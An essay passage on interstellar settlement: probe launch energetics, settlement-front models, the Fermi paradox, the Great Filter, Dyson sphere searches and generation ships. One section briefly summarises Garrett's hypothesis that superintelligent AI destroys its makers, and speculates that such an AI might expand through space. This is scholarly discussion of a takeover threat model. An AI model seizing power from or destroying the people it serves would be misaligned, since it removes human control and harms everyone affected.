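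Collisions would gradually destroy unmaintained swarms. *Ground to Dust* (2025) concludes that most would last no more than a few million years. The launch would take far less time than that.

### Where the six hours comes from

The title of the paper refers to the fusion probes, and the calculation is short:

1. At 80 per cent of c, γ is 1.667, so a 15-tonne probe has a kinetic energy of 9 × 10²⁰ joules, about 18 months of the world's energy use.
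2. Two probes for each of 762 million galaxies make 1.52 billion probes, with a total of 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules.
3. The Sun gives out 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. The swarm converts a third of this, and the launchers pass on half of that, which leaves 6.3 × 10²⁵ watts.
4. Dividing the energy by the power gives 21,600 seconds, or six hours.

| | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter | No rocket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch speed | 50% of c | 80% of c | 99% of c | 99% of c |
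| Probe mass | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg | 1 kg |
| Farthest reach, light-years | 4.0 billion | 7.6 billion | 13.3 billion | 13.3 billion |
| Galaxies within reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.13 billion | 4.13 billion |
| Probes per galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Total energy, joules | 1.1 × 10²⁹ | 1.4 × 10³⁰ | 5.3 × 10²⁹ | 9.1 × 10²⁸ |
| Launch time, 30-gram replicators | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours | 24 minutes |
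| Launch time, 500-tonne replicators | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years | 754 years |

These galaxy counts are lower than Ord's 20 billion, partly because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies. The fission probes also travel only about a quarter as far as light could, despite leaving at half its speed, because the expansion of space slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes. The preprint gives the 1-kg probe's kinetic energy as 5.47 × 10¹⁸ joules, which is ten times too high. The total in the table uses the correct figure, 5.47 × 10¹⁷ joules.

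The antimatter launch would take 2.3 hours only if making antimatter wasted almost no energy. With today's methods, the whole swarm would need nearly 20,000 years just to make the fuel.

The launches could be spread over centuries instead of a single day. If the 30-gram replicators and their engines worked, a swarm a millionth of the size could send the same fusion probes in about 685 years, still within a millennium. Even with collectors as thick as the ones planned for Mercury, this smaller swarm would need only the material from an asteroid about 70 km across, so the heat problem on Mercury doesn't threaten the energy supply.

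### If the replicators weigh 500 tonnes

With Freitas's 500-tonne replicator, only the fission and rocketless launches would take less than a thousand years, and neither works as described. The fission probes would weigh nearly 600 million tonnes each and together need about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ tonnes of uranium. That is roughly 40,000 times the 3 × 10¹² tonnes or so that Armstrong and Sandberg estimate Mercury contains.

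The rocketless probes would rely on the expansion of space to slow down. The preprint suggests this only for the most distant galaxies, but its table includes all 4.13 billion. By the preprint's equations, a probe launched at 99 per cent of c would take about 67 billion years to slow to 10 per cent of c relative to the galaxies around it. Only about one target galaxy in 400 is far enough away for a probe to slow that much on the way. The other probes would still be moving faster than Daedalus when they arrived, and would have no way to stop.

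A magnetic sail might solve the braking problem, since a probe could slow down over thousands of light-years within a galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg left sails out because they wanted to use only conventional rockets. They also suggest aiming at clusters or superclusters of galaxies and spreading out from there, which could cut the energy needed by a factor of a hundred or a thousand. Launching the 500-tonne replicators with fusion engines would then take between 11 and 114 years, but humanity would no longer send a probe directly to every galaxy. To do that within a thousand years using fusion engines, it would have to limit each replicator to at most about 44 tonnes.

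### Firing the probes

Armstrong and Sandberg would launch the probes with coilguns, which use magnetic fields to pull an object along a barrel, or push them with lasers or particle beams. They cite designs that could in theory be almost perfectly efficient, but assume only 50 per cent efficiency. Existing electromagnetic guns reach a few kilometres a second, whereas 80 per cent of c is about 240,000 kilometres a second.

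The acceleration needed to reach that speed in a barrel of length L is (γ − 1)c²/L. In a barrel as long as the distance from Earth to the Sun, a 15-tonne fusion probe would have to withstand 41,000 times Earth's gravity for about 17 minutes. Artillery shells survive comparable forces, but only for a few thousandths of a second. A barrel ten times as long would reduce the acceleration to a tenth.

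To finish in six hours, the launchers would have to fire 70,000 probes a second. They would waste half their power as heat, and shedding it at 1,700°C would take radiators with about 140,000 times Earth's surface area. Over 500 years, the launchers could fire one probe every ten seconds, and the radiators would need about a fifth of Earth's surface area. That is still far beyond any existing industry, but it is much more believable than launching every probe in six hours.

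Aiming is also difficult. A galaxy drifting sideways at 300 km a second moves a million light-years in a billion years, ten times the width of the Milky Way's disc. Sandberg assumes that astronomers can predict this motion well enough that the probes will need to make only small corrections.

### Later versions of the design

Armstrong now thinks a probe could brake without a rocket. The engineer Eric Drexler suggested to him that a carrier could fire its payload backwards from a gun as it approaches the target, or release the payload with a sail and slow it with a laser. The carrier would fly on, and because the payload wouldn't need its own fuel, the rocket equation wouldn't apply. Braking a 30-gram replicator from half the speed of light would take about 4 × 10¹⁴ joules, which 5 kg of uranium could supply if no energy were wasted.

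That is a huge improvement on 31 tonnes, but the carrier would also need a launcher small enough to bring along. A gun looks unworkable, because even a barrel 1,000 km long would subject the replicator to over a billion times Earth's gravity. Armstrong thinks the laser and sail are probably more realistic.

Sandberg describes the 2013 design as an existence proof, not an attempt to find the fastest method. In his later report, he shows that slower probes could reach much farther by stopping along the way. If a probe launched at half the speed of light stopped every billion years and its descendants built a new launcher each time, its reach would grow from 4.0 to 7.5 billion light-years and include about six times as many galaxies. Humanity would launch only the first leg, and the probe's descendants would launch the rest.

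He also considers a civilisation that can turn any matter completely into energy, which no known process does on a useful scale. By his formula, one solar system's mass, including the Sun, would be enough to send about 54,000 tonnes at 96 per cent of c to every star in the reachable universe. (The report prints a tenth of that.)

### Millions of years in flight

At 80 per cent of the speed of light, the trip to Andromeda takes 3.1 million years. Half of the 116 million galaxies within reach of the fission probes are in the outermost fifth of their range. By the paper's equations, reaching the nearer half would take about 13 billion years, nearly the present age of the universe. The most distant would take far longer, because the travel time grows without limit towards the edge of the range.

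Each replicator that arrived would then build its own swarm and launch probes to the stars around it. Armstrong and Sandberg expect two or three generations to be enough to reach nearly every star.

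## How long would settling the Galaxy take, and why do we see no one who has done it?

Ships that build more ships at every star they reach could spread across the Galaxy in several million years. That is less than a thousandth of the Galaxy's age, so an older civilisation would have had plenty of time to do it, yet astronomers have found no sign of one. Whether that is bad news for us depends on the explanation. Over the next thousand years, the same kind of expansion would take humanity only about 17 light-years.

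### The speed of a settlement front

Suppose ships travel a distance d at a speed v, and whoever or whatever arrives needs a time T to build the next ships. The edge of the settled region, or settlement front, then advances at

front speed = d / (d/v + T)

A probe travelling at 10 per cent of c would take 100 years to cover 10 light-years. If it then took 500 years to reproduce, as Freitas allowed, the front would advance 10 light-years every 600 years, or at 1.7 per cent of c. At that speed, it would cross the Galaxy's 100,000 light-years in 6 million years.

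Over a thousand years the front would advance about 17 light-years on average, but in jumps. If the first ships left today, they would arrive 10 light-years away in a century. Their successors would arrive 20 light-years away 700 years from now, and the third generation would arrive after 1,300 years. About 120 stars lie within 20 light-years, so humanity could reach at most that many in this way by 3026.

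Faster ships would make little difference because building takes most of the time. At 50 per cent of c, each hop would still take 520 years, and crossing the Galaxy would take 5.2 million years. Longer hops would help more. With hops of 100 light-years at 10 per cent of c, the crossing would take 1.5 million years, though the first ship would take 1,000 years to arrive.

### From a million years to a billion

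In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart argued that a species able to travel between stars would have settled the whole Galaxy by now. Since no aliens are on Earth, which he called "Fact A", he concluded that no other technological civilisation exists in the Galaxy. The physicist Frank Tipler made the same argument in 1980 with self-replicating probes in place of settlers. Later papers disagree about how long the two men thought settlement would take. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2020) gives about 650,000 years, which would require settlement to spread at 15 per cent of the speed of light. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) cites Hart, Tipler and a similar model by Eric Jones for a range of 4 million to 300 million years.

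Jones assumed that only settlements with large populations would send out ships. In his 1978 simulation, the frontier of settlement moved at 6 per cent of the speed of the ships. If the ships travelled at 10 per cent of the speed of light, the frontier would take about 17 million years to cross the Galaxy.

William Newman and Carl Sagan used much the same model in 1981 and reached a very different answer. They argued that a civilisation can last a long time only if its population grows very slowly, and that such a civilisation would rarely need new worlds. To see the effect of slow growth in the front formula, suppose a colony of 10,000 people must grow to 10 billion before it sends ships another 10 light-years. At 1 per cent growth a year, this takes about 1,400 years, and the front crosses the Galaxy in 15 million years. At 0.001 per cent, it takes 1.4 million years, and the crossing takes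 14 billion years, about the present age of the universe.

Newman and Sagan's model depends on the assumption that colonists leave because their planet is crowded. But emigration to other stars could hardly relieve crowding at home, and Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues point out that most human migrations probably had other causes. A colony that wanted to send a ship could do so long before its planet was full.

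Probes that don't copy themselves are slow because their number stays fixed. In *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes*, Bjørk simulated eight carrier probes, each with eight smaller probes that fly past stars at 10 per cent of c. They took 292 million years to explore about 4 per cent of the Galaxy. With 200 carriers the time fell to 15 million years, almost in inverse proportion to their number. Bjørk suggested that aliens may not have had time to find us. However, a civilisation able to build probes that work for hundreds of millions of years could presumably build more than eight carriers and explore faster.

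Barlow proposes a mission without human settlers, using slower probes that do copy themselves. They would travel at 1 per cent of c in hops of up to 100 light-years, then spend 1,000 years building a factory and new probes. A hop of the full 100 light-years would take 11,000 years including the building, so the front would move at 0.91 per cent of c and cross the Galaxy in about 11 million years. The first probes would go to 10 to 100 of the nearest stars, and after 4,500 years people on Earth would have detailed data on every star within about 30 light-years.

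The motion of the stars also spreads settlements. In 1998 Geoffrey Landis modelled ships with a limited range and settlements that sometimes stop sending them, and found that expansion could leave large regions empty. Landis kept the stars fixed, but Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues let them move at about 30 km a second relative to one another, as stars near the Sun do, so settled stars drift into empty regions. The fastest stars move at about 100 km a second, enough to carry life across the Galaxy in 300 million years even if the ships have a very short range. They conclude that crossing and filling the Galaxy would take less than about a billion years with ships that travel at only 30 km a second, not quite twice Voyager 1's speed.

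| Model | Main assumptions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Hart and Tipler | One species sends out settlers or self-copying probes | 650,000 years, or 4 million to 300 million |
| Barlow | Self-copying probes at 1% of c | About 11 million years |
| Jones | Populous settlements send ships, here at 10% of c | About 17 million years |
| Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues | Moving stars, ships at 30 km a second | Up to about a billion years |
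| Bjørk | 200 carriers at 10% of c, no copying | 15 million years for 4% of the Galaxy |
| Bjørk | 8 carriers at 10% of c, no copying | 292 million years for 4% of the Galaxy |
| Newman and Sagan | Very slow population growth | About the Galaxy's age, or longer |

The times differ mostly because the models assume different waits before each settlement sends out new ships. Crossing the Galaxy in 10-light-year hops takes 10,000 hops, so every extra thousand years of waiting per hop adds 10 million years to the total. A wait of 100,000 years turns a crossing of a few million years into one of about a billion. Whatever the models assume, the crossing takes far longer than a thousand years, because the Galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across and ships can't travel faster than light.

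### Where is everybody?

The physicist Enrico Fermi is supposed to have asked this over lunch at the Los Alamos laboratory in 1950. The Fermi paradox is the mismatch between how easily intelligent life could spread through space and the absence of any sign that it has. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009), by Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum, puts the time to settle the Galaxy at 1 million to 100 million years and the age of its thin disc at about 10 billion. A civilisation with a head start of 100 million years, only 1 per cent of the disc's age, could therefore have finished before humans existed. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that civilisations in millions of other galaxies could have reached us too.

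Wiley estimated how many alien probes should be in the Solar System. He multiplied the number of societies that have ever existed in the Galaxy, the fraction that send out self-replicating probes, the number of missions each of those societies launches and the share of the Galaxy each mission reaches. His lowest values, in that order, were 100,000, a tenth, one and a hundredth, which gave 100 probes. His highest values gave 100 billion. He called the result absurd, and this absurdity is a good argument against his starting assumption that at least 100,000 societies have existed.

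Sagan and Newman argued in 1983 that no prudent civilisation would build self-replicating probes, because a copying fault could lead the probes to consume the Galaxy or turn on their makers. They were replying to Tipler, whose position they called "solipsistic". If they were right, the absence of probes would be evidence that other civilisations are prudent rather than that the Galaxy is empty.

Wiley compared this danger with cancer. Filling the Galaxy would take about 100 billion acts of copying, whereas the cells of a human body divide about 10 million billion times in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. He inferred that the Galaxy's risk would be about a hundred-thousandth of one person's. That is true only if machines copy themselves as reliably as cells do, and nobody has built a machine that would let us check. Others have suggested that some probes would evolve to prey on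 the rest, slowing the expansion. Wiley replied that predators would struggle to catch probes moving outwards at full speed, because they too would have to stop and reproduce.

The more serious weakness in Sagan and Newman's argument is that every civilisation would have to refrain, because one reckless civilisation could fill the Galaxy on its own. A cautious civilisation might also find a safe way to expand. In Barlow's scheme, the nearest colonies ask Earth every hundred years whether to continue, and if no positive answer comes for a thousand years, they tell all the others to stop building probes. The order would travel at the speed of light and the front of the expansion at less than 1 per cent of it, so the order would catch up before the front had gone 1 per cent further. However, the plan assumes that every machine along the way passes the order on and obeys it.

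Haqq-Misra and Baum suggest that civilisations may be unable to keep up exponential growth, so those that last would expand slowly or not at all. In that case the silence would be evidence against rapid expansion by us but not against our survival. However, the calculation with moving stars shows that even very slow expansion fills the Galaxy in time, so this explanation would require every lasting civilisation to stop expanding almost completely.

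Settlements might also die out. If a settlement lasts for a time T_s and sends out a successful mission every T_l years, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues find that the share of suitable systems with living settlements tends towards

X = 1 − T_l/T_s

Suppose ships can travel 10 light-years and only 3 per cent of systems are suitable. Most settlements then have no suitable neighbour and must wait for one to drift into range, which happens about every 460,000 years. Some already have one in range, so the average time between missions is shorter, around 350,000 years. If settlements last a million years, about 65 per cent of suitable systems are occupied at any time. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues estimate that a system like ours would still have roughly a 10 per cent chance of having had no settlers for the past million years.

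The absence of aliens on Earth does not prove that the Galaxy is empty. But the result depends on how quickly traces of old settlements disappear. If geologists could detect any settlement from the past 10 million years, the same formula would put the chance that settlers had missed Earth at less than one in a million.

### The Great Filter

Robin Hanson, the economist who described history as a series of growth modes, proposed another explanation for the silence in the 1990s. He argued that dead matter has to pass through many steps to become a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. Since nobody seems to have completed them all, at least one step must be extremely improbable. He called this the Great Filter.

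The filter could lie behind us, for example at the origin of life, or ahead of us, between our present stage and settling the Galaxy. Suppose one in a million of the Galaxy's 100 billion stars produced a civilisation like ours. There would have been 100,000 such civilisations, and if none of them settled the Galaxy, our chance of doing so would look very poor. If the origin of life is so improbable that it happened only once in the Galaxy, we would see no one else whatever our chance of settling it.

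The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2008 that finding life on Mars could therefore be bad news. If life had begun there independently, then life probably starts easily, and the filter would be more likely to lie ahead of us.

A technology could be the filter only if almost every civilisation discovers it and it destroys almost all of them. John Sotos, in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), calculates how engineered diseases could do this. If a million people could each end civilisation, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in any year, the yearly risk would be one in a thousand. Half of all civilisations would be gone after about 700 years, and only one in 10²⁴ would still be sending signals after 56,000 years. At that rate, 37 per cent would last a thousand years, and any with independent settlements at several stars by then might escape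 the risk. The calculation assumes that nobody ever finds a defence.

Even a filter that lies ahead of us may be less of a barrier to modest settlement than to filling the Galaxy. Astronomers would be unlikely to notice a civilisation that had settled a hundred stars on the far side of the Galaxy, so detecting none is only weak evidence that they are rare.

### Dissolving the paradox

The Drake equation estimates how many detectable civilisations the Galaxy contains:

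N = R · f_p · n_e · f_l · f_i · f_c · L

R is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets in each such system. The next three factors are the fraction of habitable planets that develop life, the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence, and the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable. L is the number of years they remain detectable.

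Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox comes from using a single best guess for each factor when estimating the number of civilisations. In their toy example, nine factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life at a star, and each could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If all nine take the middle value of 0.1, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance that it has none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if each factor is picked at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time, because a few low values are enough to make the product tiny.

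They then combined scientists' published estimates for the real factors. The average result was 53 million civilisations in the Galaxy and the median was 100, but there was a 30 per cent chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 10 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. When they used their own judgement of what scientists know, and took into account that we have detected no one else, the chances rose to between 53 and 99.6 per cent for the Galaxy and between 39 and 85 per cent for the observable universe.

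Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence gives no good reason to be pessimistic about humanity's survival. Estimates of how often life begins could plausibly span 200 powers of ten, while those of L, how long civilisations stay detectable, span only about eight. The silence is therefore much more likely to mean that life rarely begins than that civilisations soon die out. They add that self-destruction would have to be extremely reliable to explain the silence, since even if 99 per cent of civilisations destroyed themselves, the rest could still fill the Galaxy.

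Their conclusion depends on how little we know about the origin of life. If biologists found that life begins easily, most of the uncertainty would disappear, and the lack of any sign of other civilisations would again be worrying.

### Grabby aliens

Hanson has since developed a model in which other civilisations are spreading but are too far away for us to see. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) begin *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* by asking why humans appeared so early. If life must pass several hard steps to reach our level, it is far more likely to succeed on planets that last much longer than Earth. They calculate that over 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

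Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival with "loud" aliens, also called grabby aliens, who expand steadily, visibly change the regions they control and stop new civilisations from developing there. Latecomers are rare because loud aliens have already taken the space. The model has three quantities, which the researchers estimate from the number of hard steps in Earth's history, the date of our own appearance and the fact that we see no loud aliens. They estimate that loud aliens already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, and that we could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years.

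We could fail to see such a large civilisation because it expands almost as fast as its light travels. If we ignore the expansion of space, light from a civilisation that starts a billion light-years away takes a billion years to reach us. Settlers travelling at 90 per cent of the speed of light would arrive only 110 million years later, so few observers would live at a time when they could see the settlers coming.

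In this model, finding a dead or quiet civilisation nearby would be evidence against our ever becoming loud, but the silence we observe is not. Hanson and colleagues calculate that a quiet civilisation's chance of becoming loud would have to be below about one in 10,000 for even one other quiet civilisation ever to have been active in our Galaxy. They call that chance "depressingly low", since we are a quiet civilisation too.

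The model also implies a limit on what we could settle. Each loud civilisation ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, at most 0.15 per cent of the 20 billion that Ord considers reachable. But all this assumes that humanity is typical of the civilisations that become loud, which is a lot to infer from one civilisation that hasn't yet done so.

### AI as a cause of silence

The astronomer Michael Garrett proposes in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024) that AI is the Great Filter. He assumes that technical civilisations arise in the Galaxy and soon develop AI and then superintelligence. If superintelligence usually arrives before a civilisation can survive on several planets, it could destroy the whole civilisation. L, the length of time a civilisation remains detectable, would then be short, and few civilisations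 would be detectable at any one time. If Garrett is right, our failure to detect any suggests that we face the same danger.

Garrett's argument works only if AI destroys almost every civilisation and then usually perishes too or has no wish to leave home. A superintelligence able to destroy its makers might also be able to build probes, and it would have the same billions of years to spread. An empty Galaxy is therefore evidence that AI takeovers leading to expansion are rare, as are civilisations that expand.

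In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) puts the filter slightly later. He argues that once civilisations have AI-run industry that can repair and extend itself in space, sending out small probes becomes so cheap and useful that at least one of them would do it. A 10 kg probe travelling at 1 per cent of c has a kinetic energy of 12.5 gigawatt-hours, about as much as sunlight delivers to a square kilometre near Earth's orbit in nine hours. One launch a year for 10,000 years would send a probe to each of the roughly 10,000 systems within 100 light-years. If each probe that arrived built two or three more, they could spread through the reachable region in about 10 million years.

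Such probes would use little power and would be hard to see. Ivliev infers from their absence near us that no old, stable civilisation in our part of the Galaxy ever developed self-extending industry. He thinks humanity could develop it in roughly 50 to 200 years, so if the filter lies between our present stage and that one, we would reach it soon. His argument also allows that life or intelligence may be rare, in which case we would already have passed the filter.

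The weak point in Ivliev's argument is that we could easily miss what he predicts. Nobody has searched the Moon and the asteroids well enough to rule out a dormant 10 kg probe, so not having found one is poor evidence for a filter. Ivliev admits that quiet expansion may be difficult to tell from no expansion, and he does not claim to have resolved the paradox by himself. His energy estimate also covers only moving the probe. The lightest detailed design for a self-copying machine discussed earlier weighs nearly 100 kg and can't make its own computers.

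### Searching for Dyson spheres

Large engineering projects should be easier to find than small probes. A Dyson swarm that absorbs starlight must release the energy as heat, so the star would look too bright in infrared light. Astronomers can look for this whether or not anyone is trying to communicate. The G-HAT survey searched for whole galaxies in which a civilisation captures much of the starlight, and according to Ivliev it found no obvious cases. Radio silence is much weaker evidence. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues cite a calculation that the share of the search space covered by radio searches so far is like a small pool's worth of water compared with the ocean.

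The best-known search among individual stars is Project Hephaistos, led by astronomers at Uppsala University in Sweden. In 2024 they reported seven candidates among about 5 million stars, all within 300 parsecs (just under 1,000 light-years). The candidates' infrared light matched that expected from partial Dyson spheres at about 100 to 275 K that capture 7 to 17 per cent of their star's light. Another search for unexplained infrared light produced 54 candidates that year, according to Robin Corbet's *A Less Terrifying Universe* (2025).

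All seven Hephaistos candidates are red dwarfs, the smallest and most common kind of star. Young stars often have warm dust left over from their formation, which gives off infrared light. But Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, examined the seven candidates and three similar stars and found that they were ordinary mature red dwarfs. This makes leftover dust a less likely source of the infrared light, most of which the study left unexplained.

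Several astronomers suspected that the light came from distant galaxies almost directly behind the stars. The WISE satellite, which supplied the infrared data, blurs together objects less than about 6 to 12 arcseconds apart (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Some galaxies are so dusty that they are very faint in visible light but bright in the infrared. By 2025 radio astronomers had traced the signal of candidate G to an active galaxy more than 5 arcseconds from the star.

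Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, used the James Webb Space Telescope to observe two more candidates, D and E, and found a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. A Dyson sphere at the expected temperature would be less than a hundredth of an arcsecond across, too small for the telescope to separate from the star. The galaxies account for the extra infrared light, and neither star shows a clear excess of its own. Zackrisson and colleagues think similar galaxies could explain all seven of the original candidates.

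The original team had underestimated how often this would happen. By their figures, about one star in 80,000 has a sufficiently infrared-bright galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds. They applied that rate to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at long infrared wavelengths, which gives two or three chance alignments. But WISE may have detected some of those stars only because a galaxy was behind them. The same rate applied to all 5 million stars gives about 60 alignments, although other checks would have removed many of them.

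In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) checked the other six original candidates and the three extra stars against older images. They found strong evidence of a background source for B and C, suggestive evidence for A, and marginal evidence for E, F and two of the extra stars, H and J. They found no obvious contamination of D or the remaining extra star, I. But D was one of the stars later found to have a galaxy behind it, so the lack of a visible galaxy near I gives little reason to suspect a Dyson sphere there.

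## Could living people make the journey?

The probes that might spread across the Galaxy would carry no people. A living crew could probably reach the nearest star within a thousand years, but only in a ship that shields them from radiation, spins to imitate gravity and recycles almost everything for centuries. The longest attempt to live in a sealed system lasted two years and needed extra oxygen, and no mammal has gone through a whole pregnancy in space.

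### Radiation and weightlessness

NASA's Curiosity rover measured a radiation dose of 1.84 millisieverts a day on its way to Mars in 2011 and 2012, and 0.64 a day on the surface. Sieverts measure radiation by the harm it is likely to do to living tissue. People on Earth receive about 2.4 millisieverts a year from natural sources, and NASA allows an astronaut 600 over a career. A crew would reach that limit after about 11 months in deep space, or a little over two and a half years on Mars.

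Someone who spent 80 years at the radiation levels of Curiosity's voyage would receive about 54 sieverts. A dose of 4 or 5 sieverts received all at once kills about half the people who get no treatment. Nobody knows what ten times that dose would do if spread over a lifetime, because no one has spent even two weeks beyond Earth's magnetic field. The dose would be higher between the stars, because the stream of gas from the Sun keeps many cosmic rays out of the Solar System.

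The International Space Station orbits inside that field, so its crews' health records are more useful for studying weightlessness. Without enough exercise, astronauts lose 1 to 1.5 per cent of the bone density in their hips each month. Exercise machines have reduced the loss, but in a 2022 study of 17 astronauts, nine had not regained all the strength in their shinbones a year after landing. In another study, calf muscles lost 13 per cent of their volume and about a third of their peak power in six months, even though the crews exercised. About 70 per cent of astronauts on long flights develop some swelling at the back of the eye. The longest single flight, by the Russian doctor Valeri Polyakov, lasted 437 days, less than half a per cent of a 250-year voyage.

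A spinning ship would press its crew against the outer wall, which would then feel like a floor. To match Earth's gravity g while turning at a rate ω, it needs a radius of

r = g/ω²

A spacecraft turning twice a minute, slow enough for most people to avoid motion sickness, would need a radius of 224 metres to simulate Earth's gravity. Artificial gravity of that strength would probably prevent most of the damage from weightlessness, though nobody has tested it on people for long. Weaker gravity may not be enough. When Japanese researchers kept mice in a centrifuge on the International Space Station at the Moon's gravity, a sixth of Earth's, the mice kept their muscle mass, but some of their muscle fibres changed type. Mars has 38 per cent of Earth's gravity, and no one knows whether a person could stay healthy there for life.

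Mass is the simplest protection against radiation. Earth's atmosphere puts about 10 tonnes of air above every square metre of ground. A ring with a radius of 224 metres and a tube 30 metres wide has a surface of about 133,000 square metres, so the same protection would weigh 1.3 million tonnes. A 1,000-tonne fusion ship is far too small to carry it. Taking the ring to 2 per cent of the speed of light and stopping it with the same kind of engine would use about 250 years of the world's present energy consumption, so such a ship would not be possible until there was large-scale industry in space.

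### Having children

No one has conceived or given birth in space. Soviet scientists let rats mate in orbit in 1979, but none of them had young. In the 1990s American researchers flew rats for part of their pregnancies, and the rats gave birth normally after landing. In a Japanese experiment, mouse embryos were thawed on the International Space Station and grown there for four days. They developed normal numbers of cells, but fewer survived than on the ground.

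Recent results on reproduction in space are mixed. In 2025 a Kyoto University team bred healthy mice from sperm-producing stem cells that had spent six months frozen on the International Space Station. That December, one of four mice that had spent two weeks on China's Tiangong space station gave birth to nine pups, six of which survived, but she had conceived after landing. In 2026 researchers at Adelaide University reported that sperm navigated less well in simulated weightlessness, and that about 30 per cent fewer mouse eggs were fertilised after four hours in those conditions.

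Nobody has followed a mammal from conception to adulthood in the gravity of the Moon or Mars, or under the radiation of deep space. A rotating ship with a thick shield would avoid most of this uncertainty by giving children nearly the same conditions as on Earth. Settlers on a low-gravity world would need to build spinning nurseries to do the same.

### Air, water and food

The best-known test of a closed habitat is Biosphere 2, a sealed glass building in Arizona with its own farm, rainforest and small ocean. Eight people lived in it from 1991 to 1993. Over 16 months the oxygen level fell from 21 per cent to about 14.5 per cent, roughly equivalent to being at an altitude of 4,000 metres. The managers then pumped more in. Microbes in the rich soil had used the oxygen to make carbon dioxide. Plants would normally have turned this back into oxygen, but the building's bare concrete absorbed much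 of it. The crew grew most of their food and lost about a sixth of their weight, and 19 of the 25 vertebrate species died out.

Later trials used simpler systems with tighter control. Two groups of four students took turns living in Lunar Palace 1, a sealed laboratory in Beijing, for a total of 370 days, ending in 2018. Their plants, mealworms and machines recycled 98.2 per cent of the materials they needed. The space station now recovers 98 per cent of its water and about half the oxygen from the carbon dioxide its crew breathe out, but almost all its food comes from Earth.

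Suppose a ship recycled no better than the station does for 250 years. If each person used 3.8 kg of water, 0.84 kg of oxygen and 0.6 kg of dried food a day, the ship would need to store about 7 tonnes of water, 38 tonnes of oxygen and 55 tonnes of food for each berth. That is 100 tonnes per berth, or 100,000 tonnes for a constant crew of 1,000. This is small compared with 1.3 million tonnes of shielding, and water could serve as part of the shield.

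But food wouldn't keep for 250 years, so the crew would have to farm. The astrophysicist Frédéric Marin and his colleagues calculated in 2019 that 500 people on a mixed diet would need 0.45 square kilometres, nearly eleven times the area of a single floor running round the ring. The crew would need stacked fields or a much larger ship, with lamps in place of the Sun. They would also have to repair every pump and lamp without deliveries. That would be harder than recycling 98 per cent of the water, and no trial has tested such repairs for even two years.

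### The smallest crew

A worldship, or generation ship, is a large, slow vessel on which generations live and die during the voyage. Estimates of the smallest crew that could complete the voyage range from about a hundred people to tens of thousands. In his 2007 essay *The High Frontier, Redux*, the science-fiction novelist Charles Stross guessed 200, because he thought a stable society would need about as many people as a large troop of primates.

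| Estimate | People | Voyage | What the estimate guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin and Camille Beluffi, 2018 | 98 | 6,300 years | Inbreeding, with strict rules about who has children together |
| John Moore, 2002 | 160 | 200 years | A shortage of partners who aren't close relatives |
| Stross, 2007 | 200 | 420 years | Social collapse, with frozen embryos to add genetic variety |
| Cameron Smith, 2014 | 14,000 to 44,000 | 150 years | Loss of genetic variety, even after a disaster |

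Small populations lose genetic variety by chance, because some gene variants don't reach the next generation. After t generations, the share that remains is

H = (1 − 1/2N)^t

Here N is the effective population, roughly the number of people who have children. If N is 50 and a generation lasts 25 years, a crew keeps 90 per cent of its genetic variety after 250 years but only 67 per cent after a thousand. If N is 500, it keeps 96 per cent after a thousand years. Smith proposed such a large crew partly so that the population could survive a catastrophe without losing its variety, whereas Marin and Beluffi relied on rules that many people would refuse to obey.

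Frozen sperm and eggs would restore lost genetic variety while adding almost no mass, so genes probably don't set the minimum population, but skills might. In an interview recorded in *Charles Stross*, Stross told Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who was studying whether space colonisation is feasible, that industrial civilisation probably needs at least a billion people. He thought a colony able to replace it would need at least hundreds of thousands. That figure assumes people do the work. If machines could run a self-copying factory, as an industrial explosion requires, a few hundred people might be enough. Without such machines, a worldship would have to carry the population of a small country.

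### Chrysalis

In 2024 the Initiative for Interstellar Studies, a British non-profit organisation, invited teams to design a worldship for a 250-year voyage. *Project Hyperion Competition Results* (Davies, 2025) gives the required population as 500 to 15,000, but press reports give 500 to 1,500. The designs had to include artificial gravity, life support and a way to pass on knowledge. The competition was mainly about the habitat and its society, not the engines.

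The winning ship, Chrysalis, is 58 km long and could carry up to 2,400 people. Its five designers planned to build it in space and prepare its first crew in Antarctica. The jury praised the modular structure and the protection against radiation, but thought the cultural side needed more work. The third-placed entry, Systema Stellare Proximum, did examine the society on board. It describes a crew who live in a ring inside a hollow asteroid and are deeply divided over ideology by the end of the voyage.

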